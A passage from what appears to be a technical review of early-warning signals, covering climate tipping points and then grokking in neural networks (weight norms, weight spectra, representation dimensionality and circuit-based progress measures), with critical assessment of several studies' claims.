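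The real data were a further problem, because ships and instruments covered the ocean poorly before the middle of the twentieth century and each temperature dataset fills the gaps differently. Some methods smooth the early decades more than the later ones, so the variance can rise simply because coverage improves. Of the datasets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only the one behind the 2023 forecast showed variance rising over the whole period. Using other datasets with the same fingerprint moved the estimated collapse from this century to after the year 3000, and using other fingerprints moved it to after 4700. Allowing for these uncertainties, the researchers put the range at 2050 to infinity, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

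They still defend the more limited claim that the circulation has lost stability. The restoring rate has moved significantly towards zero even after they allow for uncertainty in the data, and this finding needs no assumption about the future. Lohmann (2026) doubts even this limited claim in *Predicting tipping points*. In several climate models, the volume of water that the circulation carries is a good order parameter because it clearly separates the two states after a collapse, but it shows no warning beforehand. Studies of one simulated collapse found as many regions and variables with falling variability as with rising variability. Observed temperatures and salinities show a similar mixture, so rising variability in one chosen place is weak evidence of lost stability.

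These signals can also appear late when conditions change quickly. Lohmann simulated a fold whose control parameter changed quickly compared with the system's recovery. Averaged over 10,000 runs, variance and autocorrelation rose steeply before the jump, but only long after the control parameter had passed the fold. The rise was much smaller in single runs analysed with moving windows and detrending, as real data must be. Greenhouse gas levels are changing quickly compared with the deep ocean's response, so the signals could be late or weak there too.

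Lohmann sees a "catch-22" in this approach. Slowing down is attractive because researchers should be able to detect it without a realistic model of the system. But for the same reason, it cannot show whether the next change will be a full collapse, a partial one or a minor rearrangement of currents, so researchers still need a realistic model to find that out.

### Practical lessons

One lesson is to test each method on systems where the right answer is "no warning". These can be surrogate series, simulated systems that cannot tip, or collapses caused by chance. Unlike these, an untouched control system has the same weather and is measured with the same instruments as the system being studied. Climate scientists have no such control for the Atlantic, but researchers can train as many control neural networks as their budget allows.

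Combining several indicators also helps, mainly by reducing false alarms. In the lake data, combined indicators did well on series without a transition but were right only about half the time on series with one. Agreement between indicators is less convincing when the same flaw in the data affects them all. For example, merging records from successive satellites can artificially raise autocorrelation, and filling gaps can artificially raise variance. Lohmann therefore recommends starting from the mechanism, by using realistic models to work out which quantity should slow down and checking that it fits the suspected feedback, before looking for a signal in observations.

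A more modest use of the signals is to rank systems by resilience, meaning how well they recover from disturbance, without predicting when one will collapse. In *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008), a news report on the ancient climate shifts, Scheffer said that it was difficult in practice to tell how close a tipping point was. Comparing a lake's recovery with its own past, or with that of similar lakes, can help a manager decide where to look first and requires no estimate of the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues favour measures of stability because they apply whether or not a system has a tipping point. However, the slowest system to recover is not necessarily the closest to collapse.

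## Weight norms and weight spectra

The weight norm takes the least compute to monitor of any internal quantity, because calculating it requires only the weights and no data. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) found that the calculation took about a tenth as long as a training step in a small transformer. Many researchers expected a falling norm to precede grokking, but recent measurements conflict on whether the norm changes before or after test accuracy, and on whether it falls at all.

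### Why researchers expected the norm to matter

A network that has fitted its training data can usually still change a great deal without spoiling the fit. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, including 2.5 and −0.5, which give 5.5 for 3 + 4. Within about 10 steps, training finds a pair that fits. After that, weight decay drives nearly all the change, moving the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards the point with the smallest norm. The model reaches that point, (1, 1), after a few hundred steps and can then add any two numbers correctly.

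*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the same two stages for very weak weight decay. The network first fits the data and then drifts slowly towards a smaller norm. However, the derivation doesn't show that test accuracy improves during the drift, because that depends on whether the solution with the smallest norm is the right one, as it is for addition.

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the delay. They found that networks generalise best when the norm is near some value w_c, while any norm above w_c allows a good fit to the training data. A network that starts with a larger norm, w₀, therefore memorises first and generalises only once weight decay has brought the norm down. If the norm shrinks as w₀ exp(−γt), where γ is the strength of weight decay, this takes a time

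t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

For example, if the weight norm has to halve and shrinks by 0.1% per step, the delay is about 700 steps. Liu and colleagues found that, in a small network, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data didn't depend on it.

Varma and colleagues also give the norm a central role, but for a different reason. As the training set grows, storing answers becomes less efficient, meaning it takes a larger norm to give equally confident answers, because each new example needs its own entry. A mechanism that computes the answers can handle new examples unchanged. There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which storing is more efficient. They tested this by further training networks that had grokked on only a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went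 back to memorising and their test accuracy collapsed, whatever the strength of weight decay.

These two explanations suggest different timing for the fall in the weight norm. If the norm has to reach w_c before the network can generalise, its fall should be an early warning. If it falls because an efficient mechanism is replacing an inefficient one, much of the fall should happen during the replacement. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, the efficient mechanism began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and the total norm fell as this mechanism replaced the inefficient one.

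### When weight decay pulls the norm down

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained plain networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings, all with weight decay. Kataria tracked the weight norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial gap between memorisation and grokking. In all 14, the norm fell steadily between the memorisation step and the grokking step, to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation.

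This steady fall is a poor warning of grokking. A monitor triggered by the start of the fall would go off soon after memorisation, whether grokking was 100 steps away or 100,000. It could also go off in runs that never grok, because weight decay tends to shrink the weights in those networks too. The 14 runs include no such cases.

The norm at the memorisation step did not predict when a network would grok (the rank correlation was 0.06). Kataria argues that networks grok sooner when their norm falls faster, but gives no correlation and lists the claim in an appendix as a prediction. Even if it holds, the rate may largely reflect the chosen settings, since stronger weight decay both shrinks the weights faster and brings grokking forward. Kataria's formula based on the settings alone typically predicts the grokking step to within a factor of about 1.5. To be useful, the norm would have to improve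 on that formula or distinguish between runs with identical settings.

The norm's level is more informative when the settings stay fixed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given network, task and weight decay, grokking occurs at nearly the same norm every time. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the grokking time changed sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Manir and Rupa found a similar threshold. When they replaced one common activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) with another, the norm reached the threshold 6.9 times faster, but the threshold stayed the same.

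This fits the idea of a critical norm, but the critical value changes with the training recipe. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, it was about 49, 55 or 63 depending on weight decay, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97. Developers would need earlier runs of the same recipe to set an alarm threshold. Predicting the time of the jump would still be difficult, because the norm changes slowly around it. If the norm were falling by 1% every 500 steps, a 3% uncertainty in the critical value would make the forecast uncertain by 1,500 steps.

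### One curve, several verdicts

Whether the norm leads or lags can depend entirely on the alarm rule. Suppose that a network memorises its data at step 1,000, that its norm then falls by 1% every 100 steps, and that it groks at step 6,000. A monitor that checks the norm every 100 steps could reach any of these verdicts:

| Alarm rule | Alarm at step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm starts to fall | 1,100 | 4,900 |
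| Norm below 75% of its value at memorisation | 3,900 | 2,100 |
| Norm below 75% of its value at step 3,000 | 5,900 | 100 |
| Norm below 70% of its value at step 3,000 | 6,600 | −600 |
| Percentage rate of fall changes | never | – |

Golwala's alarm went off when the weight norm dropped below 75% of its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of modular multiplication, the alarm always went off after the grokking step, by 450 steps on average with a standard deviation of 200. It was also late in every other modular arithmetic run, across several tasks, moduli and network depths. But when a larger transformer learned to combine permutations of five objects, the alarm went off at step 7,600, before the network grokked at step 20,200.

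The norm's behaviour differed less between the two cases than these verdicts suggest. After step 3,000, the norm took about 2,550 steps to fall by a quarter in the multiplication runs and 4,600 in the rearrangement run, less than twice as long. Grokking came about 2,100 steps after step 3,000 in the multiplication runs and 17,200 in the rearrangement run, about eight times as long. The alarm preceded grokking in the rearrangement run mainly because grokking came so much later there. Golwala overlooks this early alarm and describes the norm as a lagging signal throughout, apparently mistaking the lead time of about 12,500 steps for the step at which the alarm went off. The rearrangement result comes from a single run, but it is enough to show that a fixed percentage drop in the norm does not come at a consistent time relative to grokking.

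### When the norm rises

Without weight decay, the weight norm usually rises. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the cross-entropy by making it more confident in the same answers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay helps grokking mainly by preventing this growth and the rounding errors that can stop learning.

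Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, observed grokking in transformers trained without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose throughout training. They conclude that a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. However, these transformers learned partly by imitating the output probabilities of another network, which had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. With neither this teacher nor weight decay, the transformers did not grok within 15,000 steps.

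Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, provide stronger evidence because their networks had no teacher. They replaced ordinary weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros, or the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. Networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked under both penalties. With the first penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased as the networks generalised. Notsawo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty, whichever penalty is used. This suggests that a monitor should track whatever quantity training penalises, which may not be the ordinary norm.

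They also found the opposite failure in a task where a model had to recover a list of mostly zero values from too few measurements. With ordinary weight decay, the weight norm fell and the test error dropped abruptly, but the model never found the right answer. An alarm based on the norm would have detected a real change that was not generalisation.

A network can generalise while its norm stays constant. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay before generalisation in an arithmetic task by holding the norm at a small value. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes networks with a fixed norm that generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds. The paper attributes this to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Either smaller weights or a higher ordinary learning rate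 will increase the effective rate, and the researchers could trigger grokking at chosen moments by increasing it.

Golwala's interventions also suggest that shrinking the weights is only part of the explanation. In three runs, cutting weight decay to a tenth shortly before the expected jump delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth instead prevented grokking within 20,000 steps in two of the three runs. Under the update rule Golwala used, each change reduces the direct shrinkage per step by the same factor, so the learning rate must also matter in some other way. Truong and colleagues ran a control experiment with matched norms and likewise conclude that the collapse of spectral entropy, not a change in the norm, is the immediate precursor of generalisation.

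### What the spectrum of a weight matrix adds

The norm measures the total size of the weights but not how they are arranged. The spectrum of a weight matrix W with N rows is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which show how strongly W stretches its inputs in different directions. These eigenvalues add up to the squared norm of W divided by N, so two matrices with the same norm can still have very different spectra. For example, a few directions may dominate in one matrix, while all directions matter about equally in the other.

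Random matrices provide a baseline. If the entries of a large square matrix are independent random numbers with variance σ², nearly all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4σ². Training usually adds a tail of larger eigenvalues. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) describe this tail by a power law, with the density of eigenvalues of size x proportional to x^(−a). A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. According to the theory behind their software, WeightWatcher, a layer with an exponent above 5 or 6 is still close to random, an exponent of 2 is ideal, and an exponent below 2 indicates overfitting.

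Their second measure is the number of "correlation traps". To count them, they first shuffle all the entries of the matrix. This destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, so the spectrum should then look random. A trap is an eigenvalue that still lies far beyond the range expected for a random matrix. Traps can arise when a few weights are abnormally large, because shuffling does not change the size of the weights. In a 200-by-200 matrix, a single weight about 28 times the typical size is enough to produce one.

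### A late collapse of generalisation

Prakash and Martin used these measures to study a second abrupt change, which they call anti-grokking. They trained a small network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around one million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also grokked, and its test accuracy later fell to about 60%. Both figures are well above chance, although Prakash and Martin describe the result as a collapse back to chance. Both networks lost accuracy without any change in their training data, unlike the networks that Varma and colleagues moved to a smaller training set.

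| Measurement | Before grokking | Peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: mean exponent | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits with weight decay: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Modular addition: mean exponent | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition: mean traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The traps are the more consistent signal, since they appeared after the peak on both tasks. The exponent fell below 2 on the digits but rose back towards its starting value on modular addition, so an alarm set at 2 for the average exponent would have missed the collapse on that task. Prakash and Martin add that the traps can distort the estimate of the exponent.

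The run with weight decay comes closest in the study to testing for false alarms. Its accuracy declined only slightly after the peak, yet traps still appeared in both layers that Prakash and Martin examined. A rule that treated any trap as a sign of collapse would have raised a false alarm. The number of traps may be more informative, since this run had fewer than the run that collapsed.

Prakash and Martin compared these signals with four others on the digits task: the weight norm, the share of inactive neurons, the entropy of the weights (a measure of how their sizes are spread) and the effect on the outputs of deleting 10% of the weights. None clearly identified the collapse. The share of inactive neurons, for example, kept rising as it had before grokking, so it couldn't be used to tell whether a network was about to improve or was getting worse. The norm also rose throughout the main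 run. In another run with smaller starting weights, the norm did reflect the change, averaging 16.8 while the network generalised and 27.6 during the collapse. But a rising norm is hard to interpret because it also accompanies successful grokking.

Neither the traps nor the exponent amounts to an early warning of the collapse. The layers had no traps at peak accuracy, and Prakash and Martin say that traps appear right at the onset of the collapse. One spectrum from just before the collapse already contains a single trap, which hints at a short lead at most. Prakash and Martin call the exponent an early warning at one point, but in their account of the digits run it dropped below 2 "just after" test accuracy fell.

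A signal that coincides with the change can still be useful without a suitable test set, because both measures need only the weights. Prakash and Martin also applied WeightWatcher to two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found unusually many layers with exponents below 2. They suggest that this may harm performance in unpredictable ways, but acknowledge that a given exponent does not correspond to a fixed level of performance.

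## Effective dimensionality of representations

The effective dimensionality of a network's representations is the number of directions occupied by the vectors it produces when it processes examples. Unlike the spectrum of a weight matrix, it depends on the inputs as well as the weights. It usually falls around the time a network groks, but the reported timing ranges from about 1,900 steps before the jump to more than 10,000 steps after it. Most of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things and date different parts of the fall.

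### From vectors to a single number

Just before its final layer, a small transformer represents each example as a vector of perhaps d = 128 numbers. To find out how many directions these vectors use, researchers run a probe set of N examples through the network and subtract the average vector from each result. Writing zᵢ for what remains of example i, they compute the covariance matrix

C = (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_N z_Nᵀ) / N

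Its d eigenvalues, known as the covariance spectrum, are the variances of the vectors along d perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, …, p_d that add up to 1. Researchers commonly summarise these shares in one of three ways:

- The spectral entropy is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Dividing it by ln d gives the normalised spectral entropy, which is 0 when all the variation lies along one direction and 1 when every direction has an equal share.
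- The effective rank is exp(H).
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σ pₖ².

Suppose the vectors have four dimensions, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. Dividing by ln 4 (1.39) gives a normalised entropy of 0.68. The effective rank is exp(0.94), or 2.6. The participation ratio is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or 1.9, which is lower than the effective rank because squaring the shares gives more weight to the dominant direction.

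| Shares | Normalised entropy | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The same formulas work for the eigenvalues in the spectrum of a weight matrix. However, Mehendale and Chopra calculate effective rank from the matrix's singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. With the eigenvalue shares in the example, this gives an effective rank of 3.6 instead of 2.6, so effective ranks from different papers are not always comparable.

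These measures need inputs but no correct answers, and they are quick to compute. Truong and colleagues report about 8 milliseconds per check for a layer with 128 dimensions. The probe set has to grow with the layer, because N examples can vary along at most N − 1 directions. Truong and colleagues recommend at least four examples per dimension, which would mean about 16,000 examples for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The choice of examples seems to matter little, since training and test examples gave nearly identical entropies.

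### A threshold that some runs never crossed in time

The best-known evidence for a fall in dimensionality as an early warning comes from ten transformers that Truong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97. Normalised entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 at the grokking step. This corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to about 19, out of a possible 128. They call 0.609 a critical threshold and state that entropy fell below it before grokking in every run.

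Their figures contradict this. The threshold, 0.609, is the average entropy at grokking, so some runs will always grok above it. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and because entropy declined steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 can't already have passed 0.609. They also trained five more networks with the same settings, and three of these grokked above the threshold, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654.

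The lead time of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm when entropy falls by more than 0.05 over five checks (1,000 steps), about four times its average rate of decline. This alarm came before the grokking step in all ten runs. The results therefore support treating a faster fall in entropy as an early warning, but they provide little evidence for a critical level.

The level also varies by task. When transformers learned to combine permutations of five objects, entropy at grokking averaged 0.655, with a 95% interval of 0.650 to 0.660. As with the weight norm, setting a threshold would require earlier runs of the same task. The acceleration rule was less reliable here too. All ten networks grokked, on average at step 4,380, but the rule produced a timely warning in only five of them.

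Truong and colleagues blame the 1,000-step window, which they consider too long for runs that grok so soon. This is only a partial explanation, because the fall takes fewer steps in a faster run, which should make a drop of 0.05 within 1,000 steps more likely. The alarm may simply suit modular addition, the task on which they developed it.

### Forecasting the steps that remain

Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of steps left before grokking:

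steps remaining = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.709, the formula predicts about 5,500 more steps before grokking, and at 0.659 about 1,750. It accounts for 54% of the variation in the remaining time (R² = 0.54). For a run that grokked at an entropy of 0.654, it would have predicted almost 1,500 more steps at the moment of grokking.

The paper's headline error of 4.1% is much less impressive than it sounds, because it describes forecasts made one step before grokking. Always predicting that grokking will happen at the next step would give almost no error at that point. Over the whole lead-up to grokking, the typical error is about 3,000 steps, and the median forecast is off by 21%.

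The claimed advance warning of 12,370 steps is also generous. It is the average time before grokking at which the forecast first came within 20% of the right answer, which happened on average only about 2,000 steps into a run. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula predicts about 13,300 steps, close to the average length of the runs used to fit it. An early forecast is therefore little more than the average of previous runs, and would have badly misled anyone watching the replication run that took 26,500 steps. Someone monitoring a live run also couldn't tell when the forecast had become accurate.

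The gap between entropy and its threshold predicted the remaining time better than six alternatives, including the weight norm and the training error. The comparison did not include a plain step counter, which is an obvious baseline because the number of steps remaining falls by one at every step. It also pools more than 1,400 measurements from ten runs, so it contains only ten independent grokking times.

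### What the mixing experiment can establish

In the mixing experiment, Truong and colleagues blended each final vector with the vector for the next example in the batch, in proportions of 90% and 10%, to try to keep entropy from falling. The network had to give the right answer from both the original and the blended vector. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average (P = 0.044).

They then repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights so that their norm followed its usual course. Of 30 such runs, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, on average about 8,300 steps later than ordinary runs. Restoring the norm made the delay longer, which is good evidence that mixing does not delay grokking only by changing the norm.

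The case for entropy itself is weaker. Truong and colleagues say that mixing stops the covariance matrix from collapsing, but the arithmetic does not support this. In a shuffled batch, the next example is unrelated to the current one, so mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on average. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so each keeps its share of the total and the entropy does not change. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only by changing what the network learns, and learning from mixed vectors may be slower for many reasons. Rescaling may also slow training, since mixing with rescaling delayed grokking by about 3,200 steps more than mixing alone, but no runs tested rescaling without mixing.

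All ten networks trained with mixing alone eventually grokked. If mixing held entropy above 0.609, as the paper reports, these networks grokked without crossing the supposed threshold. If entropy fell below it later, the experiment delayed both the fall in entropy and grokking, so it can't show that one caused the other.

Mehendale and Chopra tried the opposite intervention on a plain network. They penalised high rank in its first layer, which cut the effective rank to 79 by step 11,500, compared with 116 in ordinary runs. The penalty delayed grokking from step 12,700 to 16,200, although it should have sped it up if a fall in dimensionality drove grokking. Since interventions in both directions delayed grokking, a delay alone is weak evidence that dimensionality matters.

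### Compression long after the jump

A few months after the spectral-entropy study, its first author published *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), an audit that seems to contradict it. The audit tested whether a network's effective rank at the grokking step describes the solution the network finally settles on. It mainly used plain networks learning addition and multiplication modulo 59. It tracked the embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each possible input number.

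Truong held each network's weight norm constant at 1 to 1.4 times the value at which ordinary runs grok. Each setting had six runs of 200,000 steps, far longer than in most grokking experiments. The audit dates compression to the step at which effective rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at grokking to its final level. The median delay after grokking was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as grokking had taken. Requiring only 80% of the fall shortens these delays to 11,500 and 10,500 steps.

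At the grokking step, effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest at addition, it fell from about 50 to about 7. Effective rank at the grokking step also did not predict which networks would compress. Two neighbouring settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at that step, but the first ended at 42 and the second at 12. The networks that stayed at 42 reached about 99% test accuracy, so a network can generalise almost perfectly while its embedding remains nearly as spread out as before.

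Transformers showed a smaller version of the same pattern. The effective rank of their embeddings was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value at the grokking step, and took a median of about 27,000 more steps to settle. These results come from fewer runs, because only 16 of 21 transformers with a fixed norm reached 90% test accuracy.

The timing also depended on a common component called LayerNorm, which rescales each internal vector to a standard mean and spread. Truong calculated how much of the total fall in effective rank, from the start of training to the final level, was complete by the grokking step:

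share completed = (initial rank − rank at grokking) / (initial rank − final rank)

The share was 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm, 0.25 in the same transformer with LayerNorm, and 0.66 in the plain network. A monitor tuned on one design could therefore trigger at a very different time on another, even if the designs differ in only one component. This experiment used only a few runs per setting, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

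Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. Before running the test, Truong predicted that, if this were true, a simpler component that removes only the scale would reduce the completed share to below 0.40. The share was 0.90, so Truong rejected the idea, and the reason for the delay remains unknown.

### One fall, several dates

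The two studies are compatible, mainly because the entropy alarm marks the start of a rapid decline, while the audit marks the arrival at a final level. The same curve could steepen 1,000 steps before a jump and flatten out 18,000 steps after it. The ten runs in the entropy study suggest such a curve, since entropy kept falling after grokking in all of them. It fell by another 0.039 on average before training ended, which takes the effective rank from about 19 to about 16.

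The studies also measure different objects. The vectors before the final layer depend on every earlier weight matrix and on the inputs, so they can become concentrated before any one matrix does. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Truong found that the vectors inside transformers were also still compressing at the grokking step.

In Mehendale and Chopra's 29 transformers that grokked, the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the largest layer began its main fall about 1,900 steps before the grokking step. By then, test accuracy had reached 34% on average. Most of the fall (63%) came after the grokking step. In their plain networks, effective rank barely moved during the jump in test accuracy and began to fall thousands of steps later.

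| Source | Measured in | Event | Test accuracy that counts as grokking | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra | Transformer, weight matrix | Main fall begins | 95% | 1,900 steps before |
| Truong and colleagues | Transformer, final vectors | Entropy falls by 0.05 in 1,000 steps | 99% | 1,020 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Transformer, weight matrix | Fall is steepest | 95% | 900 steps after |
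| Mehendale and Chopra | Plain network, first layer | Rank is 1% below its peak | 95% | 6,400 steps after |
| Truong | Plain network, embedding (addition) | 90% of the later fall is complete | 90% | 18,000 steps after |
| Truong | Transformer, embedding | 90% of the later fall is complete | 90% | 27,000 steps after |

The share of the fall that comes before grokking also depends on where the measurement starts. A network begins with random weights, which spread over all directions, and weight decay gradually erases them. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, this alone reduced the effective rank of the same matrix to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. The share of the total fall that comes before the grokking step is 68% if this early decay counts as compression and 37% if it does not. Truong's share of 0.87 includes any such decay, so it does not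 mean that 87% of the reorganisation linked to grokking was visible in advance.

Looser descriptions of the timing hide these distinctions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the drop in validation loss during grokking coincides with the discovery of low-rank solutions in all the weight matrices, both in modular arithmetic and in image classification. Truong disputes the word "coincides" because the embedding keeps compressing for so long. But a fall that is steepest 900 steps after the jump would look simultaneous with it on a plot covering a whole training run.

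In the same work, neither grokking nor low-rank weights appeared without sufficient weight decay. But Mehendale and Chopra's plain networks grokked without any weight decay at about step 12,700, and their effective rank later fell by 15%. With the strongest weight decay in that comparison, the networks grokked at step 13,400 and effective rank fell by only 0.5%. The growth of a few dominant directions lowered the effective rank, and weight decay restrained that growth.

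The late fall in effective rank in these networks also depended on a tiny constant in the update rule, normally there only to prevent division by zero. When Mehendale and Chopra raised the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ at step 20,000, effective rank ended at 118 instead of 105. Test accuracy stayed at 100% either way, so effective rank can change substantially without a change in test accuracy.

### Measuring dimension on a curved surface

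Entropy, effective rank and participation ratio count the linear directions in which a set of vectors varies, which can exaggerate how complicated the set is. For example, points on a circle vary in two directions, but the angle alone is enough to locate each one. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set, so a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

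Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points. For each vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest one. If F(μ) is the proportion of vectors for which this ratio is below μ, then the dimension is approximately

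−ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

Half the ratios are below 1.41 in two dimensions and below 1.07 in ten, because a point's nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far from it. The method gives only an estimate because it assumes that the points are about equally dense around each vector.

Brown and colleagues trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division, varying the amount of training data and the weight decay. The intrinsic dimension of the last layer dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in the networks that grokked and 16.2 in those that had not grokked by step 40,000. *Less is More* (2025), which measures the dimension around individual points and averages the results, also finds that the drop coincides with the rise in validation accuracy in each run, so neither result provides an early warning.

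The two groups of networks had different settings, so the gap between 8.5 and 16.2 could come partly from weight decay itself. Stronger weight decay tends to make grokking happen earlier, and Brown and colleagues show that it also lowers intrinsic dimension in image classifiers. Separating this direct effect from any link between dimension and grokking would require runs with identical settings.

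In some runs that grokked late, intrinsic dimension rose briefly as grokking began and then fell below its earlier level. An alarm triggered only by a fall would have missed the start of the change. Brown and colleagues suggest that the network may have been escaping from a poor solution, but they did not test this.

### When the fall means nothing

Mehendale and Chopra also tested for false alarms, using a version of the inverse participation ratio, which rises as a matrix becomes concentrated in fewer directions. Their alarm went off when the measure rose more than three standard deviations above its average over the first 5,000 steps. It preceded grokking in all 14 transformers that grokked in the first batch of runs, with a median lead time of 1,625 steps, but it also went off in all seven that never grokked.

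Using the first 10,000 steps as the baseline reduced the false alarms to three out of seven. But it cut the median lead time to 750 steps, and five of the 14 networks grokked before the baseline period ended. In the plain networks, measures of this kind were nearly always late, by a median of 8,000 steps or more.

Concentration is a poor guide because a network can compress its vectors onto directions that are not useful. The clearest case is Truong and colleagues' plain network learning addition modulo 41, whose entropy collapsed although it never grokked. Networks that solve modular addition usually represent numbers as waves, but this network's main directions had almost no correlation with such waves (at most 0.05). The five extra transformers trained on addition modulo 97 also compressed their vectors, but onto directions that encoded the answer, with an average correlation of 0.62 at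 the grokking step.

Truong and colleagues suggest that the plain network failed to grok because it lacked attention layers. But a lack of attention layers does not always prevent grokking, because plain networks with other designs and settings grokked in both Truong's audit and Mehendale and Chopra's experiments. Truong and colleagues also propose abandoning any run whose entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for 30,000 steps, and report that this rule identified all their plain networks that failed to grok. It would not have identified the network they describe in detail, whose entropy ended far below the threshold.

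### A different quantity with the same name

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) uses "effective dimensionality" to describe how far a disturbance spreads through the gradient, rather than to count directions. The gradient is the list of numbers that determines how each weight changes at the next step. Wang links the weights in an artificial network of neighbours. Any weight whose gradient is in the top 10% passes 30% of it to its neighbours, which may push them over the same limit. The size of the avalanche is the number of transfers before this stops.

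Wang's dimensionality D is the exponent in the relation

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

where N is the number of weights. If D is 1, doubling the number of weights doubles the largest avalanche. At the values Wang reports, 0.90 before the transition and 1.20 after it, doubling N multiplies the largest avalanche by about 1.9 and 2.3 respectively. Random gradients gave 0.99.

D rose where measures based on spectra usually fall, but the results do not conflict because D and those measures describe different things. D is impractical as a live warning because estimating it requires networks of several sizes. Wang used eight, with between 81 and 2,001 weights. D rose gradually over the period in which these networks made their jumps, so the experiment does not establish a lead time for any single network. The experiment also contains no delayed generalisation, because the networks learned a logical function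 with only four possible inputs, all in the training set. However, Wang cites a companion study that found that D changed in the same way in a transformer that did grok.

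## Class separation and known circuits

Because compression can occur without grokking, researchers also look for more specific structure that would help the network answer new questions, such as a known algorithm or a separate cluster of vectors for each answer. Some measures of this structure have detected progress thousands of steps before a jump. However, the clearest cases require knowing the algorithm in advance, and the main measure that avoids this needs labelled test examples, which can be used to measure improvement more directly.

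### An algorithm made of waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number a by the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It combines the waves for a and b into waves for a + b, then gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

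cos(w(a + b − c))

This term equals 1 when c is the right answer. At a single frequency, it is also close to 1 for some wrong answers. With k = 14, for example, it is 0.998 for an answer that is off by 8. But with k = 35 it is −0.99 for the same answer, so adding up the terms for several frequencies singles out the right one. The transformer in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

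Nanda and colleagues used this finding to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the behaviour still looks flat. To compute the restricted loss, they keep only the waves at the five frequencies in the network's outputs. This loss falls as the waves become able to give the right answers by themselves. To compute the excluded loss, they remove those waves and test the network on its training examples. This loss rises as the network starts to rely on the waves instead of stored answers.

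The transformer had memorised its training set by about step 1,400. Between then and step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

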